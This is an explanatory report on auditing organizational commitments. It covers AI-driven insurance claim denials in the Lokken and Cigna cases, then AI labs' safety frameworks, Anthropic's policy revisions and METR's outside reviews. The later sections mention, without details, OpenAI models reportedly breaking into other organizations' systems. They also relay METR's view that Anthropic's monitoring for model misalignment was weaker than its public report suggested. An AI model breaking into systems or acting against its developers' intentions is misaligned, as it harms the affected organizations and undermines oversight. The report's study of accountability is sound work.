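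Errors about treatment are more dangerous. Fox and colleagues found that two scribes had recorded a treatment as delivered although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. If a hospital billed Medicare for that treatment, the claim would be false. One such error would probably be an honest mistake, but a hospital that kept billing from these notes after its own audit found a pattern of errors could be acting recklessly. An invented physical examination may matter less, because the price of most office visits now depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent.

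Software vendors can be liable too. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million. The Justice Department alleged that the company had obtained a required certification by programming in only the drug codes that the test would use, instead of giving the software access to the full list. Doctors who bought the software then claimed federal incentive payments for using certified software. The government alleged that the company had caused those claims to be false, though the doctors may have believed they were true.

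## Proving the gap: court-ordered disclosure, records and audit samples

Most of these claims depend on what happened inside an organization, and most of the evidence is in its own files. A plaintiff can ask a court to order disclosure of those files. An auditor usually needs the organization's permission, but can then choose cases systematically.

### Why the court refused to split discovery

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to divide discovery in *Lokken* into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny skilled nursing care to the eight named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then seek summary judgment, and the plaintiffs would get evidence about the wider class only if their claims survived.

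The request had some logic, because if physicians really decided all eight cases, the company would have searched thousands of other people's files for nothing. But the members allege a company-wide practice, and eight files might contain physicians' signatures without showing whether the physicians were free to disagree with the program.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) that the split would save time only if UnitedHealth won summary judgment. If it lost, the members would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. She also expected constant disputes over whether a document concerned the named plaintiffs or the class, because many documents concern both. UnitedHealth had first asked for the split almost two years into the case, after resisting discovery several times.

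### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

The two sides kept arguing about how much the members could see. In March 2026, Judge Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on seven categories of evidence (*Order*, 2026).

| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Procedures for deciding claims for skilled nursing care, and documents discussing nH Predict | Procedures for two other kinds of facility where it doesn't use nH Predict |
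| Development of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its design goals, and whether the company meant it to supplant physicians; names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying the company to handle post-acute claims, and on expected savings | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into its use of AI for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
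| Incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| AI Review Board | Its records on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing excluded |
| People involved | Names and contact details of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 class members; names of those who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for the whole class, which could mean thousands of employees |

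UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for these members in July 2019 and argued that nothing earlier was relevant. Judge Elkins ordered it to produce policies going back to January 2017 so the members could compare its practice before and after. She cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't prove that software made the decisions, because UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor and a new program at the same time. The older policies and training materials may help separate their effects.

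A disclosure order does not guarantee that the documents will be produced. Judge Elkins allowed 21 days, then extended the deadline in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). By August the parties were fighting over other records, the bids UnitedHealth submits to Medicare. The members' lawyers say in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* that the company would respond only if they accepted its new filed-rate defense.

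### Why purpose and use can matter more than code

The members didn't get the source code, but they probably lost little, because their contract claim is about who made the decisions and on what basis, and the same code can be used in very different ways.

Suppose the program predicts that a patient will need 20 days of nursing care. One insurer uses the estimate to arrange help at home, and a physician decides from the patient's records when coverage ends. Another insurer disciplines physicians who approve more than 20 days. Both insurers use the same code, so the difference would appear only in training materials, emails and bonus plans.

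UnitedHealth says it resembles the first insurer. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's care coordinators, who number about 2,000, can approve care, but only its roughly 122 medical directors, all physicians, can deny it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. But coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The program could therefore influence when a physician considers ending coverage, even if the physician never sees its estimate.

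The members could test this by comparing the predicted discharge dates with the dates coverage ended. Close agreement alone wouldn't prove much, because an accurate forecast would also produce it. The most useful evidence would come from patients who recovered much more slowly than predicted. If UnitedHealth usually stopped paying for them on the predicted date, its account would be hard to believe.

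The incentive records may be just as important. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) relays reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for judgment, but if it applied to an average over many patients, a physician could still approve a long stay for one of them. The internal documents should show which it was.

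Code and data matter more for other commitments. An examiner needs the right version of a credit model to check the reasons on a refusal notice, and Betterment's promise of daily account checks was a claim about what its software did. Even in *Lokken*, the medical guidelines that were left out might have helped the members argue that the program's estimates did not measure "the appropriateness of care", which UnitedHealth's documents give as a basis for decisions.

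### Evidence from regulators, shareholders and employees

People who can't sue, or haven't yet, may be able to use other sources of evidence. Regulators can ask companies for information. Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* reported that state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers requested information from Cigna after ProPublica reported on its PxDx program in 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) noted that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states.

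State insurance regulators also carry out market-conduct examinations to check how an insurer treats its customers. Examiners typically draw a sample of claim files and compare them with the law and the insurer's own procedures. The NAIC's handbook for these examinations uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims. Above that rate, examiners may treat the errors as a general business practice. States often publish the final reports but keep the working papers confidential. For Medicare Advantage plans, CMS conducts most of these checks.

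Shareholders have a right to inspect some corporate records. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a shareholder must have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and some credible evidence for the suspicion. Since the state amended its law in 2025, the right has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes and materials given to directors. A shareholder would rarely get reviewers' emails this way, but she might learn that the board had received a report about the gap, which would help show scienter in a securities case.

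Employees often know about a gap first. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum relied on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. Two former Cigna doctors asked not to be named because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. Companies also may not use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting to the SEC. An employee who goes to a newspaper has much less protection.

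### Turning a sentence into an audit

Suppose an insurer tells its members, "A licensed physician reviews every denial," and asks an auditor to check six months in which it denied 40,000 claims as medically unnecessary.

The auditor first has to turn the sentence into an audit criterion. The word "reviews" is too vague to test, so she replaces it with acts that leave a record. Before the insurer sent each denial, a physician with a current license and the power to approve the claim must have opened the patient's clinical records and written a reason specific to that patient.

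She then defines a deviation as any denial that fails one of these conditions. She should settle borderline cases, such as when a physician opened the records an hour after the letter went out, before she sees the results. Otherwise, the insurer can argue that each failure was an exception.

Other sentences need the same treatment.

| Sentence | Audit criterion | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "We test our models for bias every year." | Each model in use has a dated test report from the past 12 months that covers every group named in the policy | A missing or late report, or one that leaves out a group |
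| "Our reviewers are free to overrule the software." | Reviewers can change a result without a manager's approval, and nobody penalizes them for how often they do it | A required approval, or an override quota in a performance review |

The population is the full set of cases from which the auditor draws her sample. She should take it from the system that sends denial letters, because a list kept by the physicians' department would omit any denial that never reached a physician. If there are 40,000 letters but only 38,500 review records, she already has 1,500 denials to ask about.

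Plaintiffs have trouble with this step too. In March 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to certify a class of patients who said that UMR, a UnitedHealth unit, had not fully covered care to prevent HIV infection. Their expert had tried to infer from claims data why doctors ordered certain tests, and the judge did not consider this a reliable way to identify the class, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026).

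Something similar happened to the three Cigna members who could not sue over the use of PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California relied on Cigna's statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that it had no such letters for these members. These disputes are much easier to resolve when an organization logs which cases its software handled, whichever side the log supports.

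The auditor should draw the sample herself with a random number generator and keep the settings so others can reproduce the sample. For each case, she checks what the physician opened and when, what the software recommended, and whether the physician changed the result.

A log can show that a file was open on someone's screen but not that anyone read it, so the auditor also interviews reviewers, preferably alone. She might ask each one to describe the last time they disagreed with the software and what happened afterward, then look up that case. Interviews can reveal pressure that logs don't record, although employees may be reluctant to criticize their employer. Her report should give the criterion, the period, the sample size and every kind of deviation she found, so that readers can judge whether she tested what the insurer had promised.

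### What a sample can show

Suppose she checks 59 randomly chosen denials and finds no deviations. She can say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%, because a 5% rate would produce 59 clean cases only about 4.8% of the time. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, she needs 299 clean cases.

| Deviations found | Cases needed to support a rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
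|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the population, provided it is much larger than the sample. If all 59 sampled cases are clean, the violation rate could still be just under 5%, which would mean almost 2,000 of the 40,000 denials broke the promise. A sample also can't prove that every denial was reviewed. If 40 of the 40,000 denials skipped review, a sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

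Now suppose she checks 200 denials and finds 12 deviations. Her best estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.1% to 10.2%. The promise is certainly false as written, and the insurer probably broke it between 1,200 and 4,100 times. The true rate could easily be above the 7% benchmark, though a market-conduct examiner might stop at the estimate because 6% is below it.

The same arithmetic supports Judge Elkins's decision not to start with eight people. Even if the named plaintiffs were a random sample, which they are not, eight clean files would only support a rate below about 31%. The 300 class members in her later order would be a much better basis for an estimate, but she didn't specify how to choose them, and the order covers the names of the staff involved, not the full case files. UnitedHealth has separately offered a sample of the class's administrative records.

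### Testing whether reviewers had time

A capacity test compares the time a promised review would take with the time the reviewers had, and it is often cheaper than auditing a sample.

The Cigna members allege that each denial took an average of 1.2 seconds, a figure from internal documents that ProPublica saw. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 requests would have taken about 16 doctors working full-time for the two months, or 5,000 hours instead of 100.

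The 1.2-second figure could be wrong, since it depends on how Cigna's system recorded time. The number of denials allows a rough check that doesn't rely on those time records. A company scorecard showed that one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had about 9.5 seconds per claim. That is too little time to open and read a patient's file, though it doesn't show that any particular denial was wrong.

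Cigna rejects this account of PxDx. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches billing codes, not AI. The company said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody is refused care. On an undated page about the process, Cigna adds that 94% of the claims are paid automatically and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match.

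In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for both sides, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information.

This reply is partly persuasive, because a doctor who knows the list of accepted diagnoses may need only a moment to see that a code isn't on it. But then the list largely determines the outcome, and the plan promised that a medical director would decide. The 94% doesn't help Cigna much, because the dispute is about how doctors handled the other 6%. The judge in the members' case wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request a doctor allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm, but he was assuming that the members' figure was right.

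A count of how often doctors took a claim out of a batch and approved it would be better evidence. Doctors who did this regularly were exercising some judgment, but if one of them signed 121,000 denials without removing any, it would be hard to call that a review. The members' lawyers began questioning Cigna's witnesses under oath in April 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*, and could ask about this.

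Comparing a company's caseload with its reviewers' available time can provide better evidence of inadequate review than of adequate review. Suppose each of naviHealth's 122 medical directors works 1,800 hours a year and spends half an hour on each case. Together they could review about 439,000 cases a year. UnitedHealth has agreed to disclose how many notices ending coverage it issued, so the members could compare that number with the directors' capacity, allowing for the other insurers that naviHealth serves. A number far above 439,000 would be a serious problem for the company. A lower number would show only that the physicians had enough time to review the cases.

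### How samples mislead

Missing logs are a common problem. Suppose the auditor samples 200 denials and finds 12 deviations and another 10 denials with no log. The deviation rate is 6.3% (12 of 190) if she leaves those 10 out, and 11% (22 of 200) if she counts them all as deviations. She should report both figures, because the logs may be missing because no physician was involved. In a lawsuit, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side.

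Reviewers may also work more carefully when they know someone is watching. If the insurer announces the audit in June and the auditor samples July's denials, the reviews she sees may be more careful than those done in May. She can avoid this by sampling cases finished before the announcement. A sudden rise in average review time after the announcement would also be worth reporting.

An overall deviation rate can hide a change that followed a software update. Suppose the insurer installed a new version halfway through the six months, and the auditor checked 100 denials from each half. If she found 2 deviations under the old version and 10 under the new one, the overall rate would be 6%, but the rate under the version now in use would be about 10%. She needs to know which version handled each case and to sample each version separately.

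Hand-picked samples are the least reliable. An insurer might offer its 50 best-documented files, while a plaintiff's lawyer has mostly met people who are angry about a denial. Appealed denials are also a selected group, so the 90% reversal rate alleged in *Lokken* may not hold for denials in general. The complaint, as Potter summarizes it, alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials, so the reversals amount to about 0.18% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrongful could be far higher, but nobody can calculate it without examining denials that patients did not appeal.

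### Attestations, certificates and internal audits

An organization that wants outsiders to believe its commitments can pay for an attestation, an independent accountant's report on whether a statement or process meets stated criteria. It can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI, or rely on its own internal auditors.

| | Attestation | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Internal audit |
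|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Independent accounting firm | Outside certification body | The organization's own audit staff, or a contractor |
| What it can establish | That a particular statement was fair, or that controls worked, on a date or over a period | That the organization has a system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems | Almost anything the auditors have the access and authority to test |
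| What it does not establish | Anything outside the chosen criteria | That a model is accurate, or that staff followed the policy in a particular case | Independence from the organization |
| Who usually sees the findings | Customers or the public, depending on the type of report | The public sees the certificate but rarely the audit report | Managers and the board |

For the sentence about physicians, an attestation would normally be the most useful of these to a member, but accountants offer different levels of assurance. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion, while a review is more limited. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant performs the tests the client asked for and reports the results without giving an opinion, so a press release about "independent testing" may describe quite modest work.

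An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with regular surveillance audits. The organization defines the scope, so an insurer could certify the department that runs its customer chatbot and leave out its claims software. Even if the claims software is in scope, the certifier mainly checks whether the insurer has a process for finding and fixing problems. An insurer whose physicians skip 6% of reviews could keep its certificate if it had found the problem and was working on it. That may be reasonable for a management standard, but a member who sees the certificate could easily think it means more.

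Internal auditors usually have the best access to logs and staff, but management may be able to limit or end their work. According to *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026), two shareholder groups allege that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. An audit department that reports directly to the board has some protection against this. Audit findings may later reach a court, unless the company can show they are legally privileged.

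The organization can weaken any of these checks by choosing easy criteria. The invented insurer could ask an accountant to confirm that "a physician's electronic signature appears on every denial". It would pass with no deviations even if its doctors signed thousands of denials in batches without opening a file. Professional standards require the accountant to use suitable criteria, but a signature is objective and easy to measure, and it matches the narrow claim the insurer asked her to check.

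The insurer might then advertise that independent accountants had verified its physician review. Even if the accountants' report was correct, the advertisement could still deceive members, who would take it to mean that physicians had considered their cases. A large customer, such as an employer buying coverage for its staff, can prevent this by writing the criteria into its contract before the audit starts.

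## What AI labs have promised in their safety frameworks and who checks

AI labs write most of the criteria that outsiders use to judge their safety work. The large US labs have each published a frontier safety framework. They have also signed pledges to governments, but these are shorter and leave most of the detail to the companies.

### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models internally and with outside experts before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that someone would need to copy a model), and to publish reports on significant new models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered much the same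 issues.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own level, so a company that set it very high could easily keep the promise.

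The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including independent board oversight and checks by outside evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary.

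### The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision, which a board committee oversees. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

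Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give substantial help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack. If a model reaches one, staff must write a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, called a safety case, and a governance body must approve it before the model's public release. Google's commitment to inform governments is weaker, because the company only "aims" to share information if such a model poses a serious risk that it has not dealt with.

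In its February 2025 framework, Meta commits to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, unless it can reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the commitment might not cover a model that is only as dangerous as competing models.

xAI's August 2025 framework includes an unusually precise condition. The company said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone who can run the test can check this, but a model that lied 45% of the time would pass.

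### Sorting Anthropic's sentences

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy contains every kind of sentence that matters for enforcement.

| Kind of sentence | Anthropic's wording | What would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Its previous Risk Report "already meets this standard" of disclosing redactions | An undisclosed redaction in that report |
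| Promise | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | More than six months without a report |
| Conditional promise | It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if certain conditions hold | Evidence that the conditions held and Anthropic carried on |
| Intention | It will "work toward a practice" of comprehensive public external review | Evidence that nobody was working toward it |
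| Aspiration | It "will strive to avoid" making goals easier just because it cannot meet them | Very little |

The last two rows also contain the word "will", so searching a framework for "will" is not a reliable way to find its promises.

A Risk Report is Anthropic's public assessment of the dangers its models pose and its safeguards against those dangers. The company must describe its evidence, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and disclose each redaction. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other labs would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

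Anthropic promises that when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". An auditor who found that Anthropic had weakened a safeguard would therefore have to check whether later reports disclosed the change before calling it a breach. Under the same kind of promise, a health insurer could stop using physicians as long as it later reported the change.

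### What changed between version 2.2 and version 3.0

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy matched levels of capability with required protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed from the start to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

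That promise already had an exception in a footnote, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic could also rewrite the standards. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that those who could added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. It first applied the standard to a model eight days after the change took effect.

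Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest safety standards are now industry recommendations. Anthropic includes itself among the developers that should follow them, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In place of its old promise, it offers regular Risk Reports, narrower conditions for delay, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says contains "not hard commitments but rather public goals."

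Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent.

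It had become difficult to tell whether a model had crossed the old thresholds, too. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying only on those judgments.

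Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told *Time* that he liked the emphasis on public risk reporting. But he worried that without a clear line that triggers a halt, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to stop is competition, but competition makes stopping hard, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard. People who relied on the old promise therefore lost something that more frequent reports don't replace, even if Anthropic is right about the effect of stopping alone.

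Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 changed several reporting rules and now requires Anthropic to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees rather than with all regular-clearance staff.

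### When Anthropic has to delay a model

The delay conditions apply only to a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable". This means either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a year in which more computing power and better algorithms together make training 9 times as effective. At double the speed, training would become 81 times as effective in a year.

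Version 3.4 narrowed the second test. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a third of its usual rate without AI systems doing research, but their work keeps it at the usual rate. AI would then account for most of the progress, but the threshold would not be met, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which has been hard to define.

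Once Anthropic has such a model, it must delay as needed if it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It must also delay as needed if its protections are weaker than those of every competitor at this level and it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with weak safeguards, and four competitors will have highly capable models within two months, three with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Neither condition for delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. One competitor's poor safeguards are enough to remove Anthropic's duty to delay, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

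Labs sometimes slow down without an obvious duty to do so. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of safety incidents. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. They go beyond what the conditional promise required of a company that is not clearly ahead, but Anthropic could presumably end a voluntary pause at any time without breaking the policy.

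### Reporting noncompliance inside Anthropic

Anthropic's policy gives employees a formal way to report a broken commitment, either anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

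Anthropic promises to investigate employees' reports promptly, correct any problem it confirms, keep a record, and protect the employee who made the report from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unconfirmed ones. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it "may" notify the public. The updated procedure, published in March 2026, also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

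Anthropic's internal reporting channel is fairly strong. Its main weakness is that the officer who receives many of the reports also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". An employee who thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold could lose the argument because the officer reads the definition differently. The employee could still raise safety concerns publicly, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from doing so, but would have to be careful about confidential information.

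Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is the closest thing in the policy to an ordinary compliance audit. The reviewer doesn't check results, so she might confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report without asking whether its conclusion was sound. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings.

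### What the study of the White House pledges measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into more specific criteria and gives each company a percentage score based on public evidence that it met them.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

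These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that scored zero might have excellent security for its weights and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. A company could also earn points for publishing a good security policy that its engineers ignore. Finding out what the companies did would require internal evidence, such as access logs and the results of attempted break-ins.

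The study provides more direct evidence on commitments to publish. If a company promised to publish a report on each significant model and nobody can find one, it has probably broken the promise.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. This seems like a weak explanation, because calling a release experimental tells users to expect faults, but people were already using the model and could have misused it from the first day. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

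OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did have more powerful models by then, but in the 2023 White House commitments, the companies defined the frontier by the best models of that time and named GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, so OpenAI owed a report under that definition. OpenAI could argue that the frontier moves as models improve. That would be a sensible rule, but it is not the most natural reading of what OpenAI signed.

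xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. It met the Seoul deadline with only a draft framework, which it said it would revise within three months. The revised version came out in August 2025, about three months late.

### Anthropic's record against its own policy

You can check some of Anthropic's promises by comparing dates. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and the company published its second Risk Report on August 14, ten days before the six-month limit. The policy also says that a report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. METR refers to the models covered as those of July 15, exactly 30 days earlier. Anthropic seems to have met both requirements.

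In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic itself also listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, though it considered the policy ambiguous on this point. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin.

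Anthropic judged that these lapses created minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three days but harder to believe about the testing techniques, because poor testing can make a model look safer than it is. The company then loosened some of the rules it had not met. For instance, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. It may well have been right, but a company that checks its own compliance and also sets the rules can easily improve its results by loosening them.

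In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse, an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Classifiers are programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers. Anthropic's policy requires this kind of disclosure when the company's practice departs from a safeguard it has described. But Anthropic couldn't report the gap before noticing it, and for those eleven months readers of its safety documents would have thought the protection was better than it was.

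Anthropic also grades its own Roadmap goals. One was to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's findings with those from bounties that ran from April to September. Unlike most safety goals, this one was specific enough for Anthropic to fail it. An outsider would still want to see how Anthropic decided which set of findings was more substantial.

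There is less evidence about conduct inside other labs, and much of it comes from leaks. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. If the report is accurate, the dismissals would bear on how seriously OpenAI took its framework, but they would not by themselves prove a breach, because the framework lets executives overrule their advisers.

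### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. One review, published in May 2026, covered the section on automated research in the February report. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of this review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update anticipated. An outside reviewer can therefore affect what a company says about its risks, even without power over the company.

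On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. The reviewers said Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

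Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

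That last finding is the best argument for outside review, because a reader could have followed all the reasoning in the public report and still overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is hardly an independent check of its models' safety.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on November 5. The reviewers had extensive internal data as well as the private report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models of July 15 might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

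This disagreement comes closer to testing compliance, because it concerns a threshold the company is supposed to watch for. It could also affect whether the policy requires an external review. Anthropic must get one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so if it underestimates one, it may not have to get the review that could reveal the mistake. METR's reviews went ahead anyway, but the policy didn't guarantee them.

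### Assessors inside the labs

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

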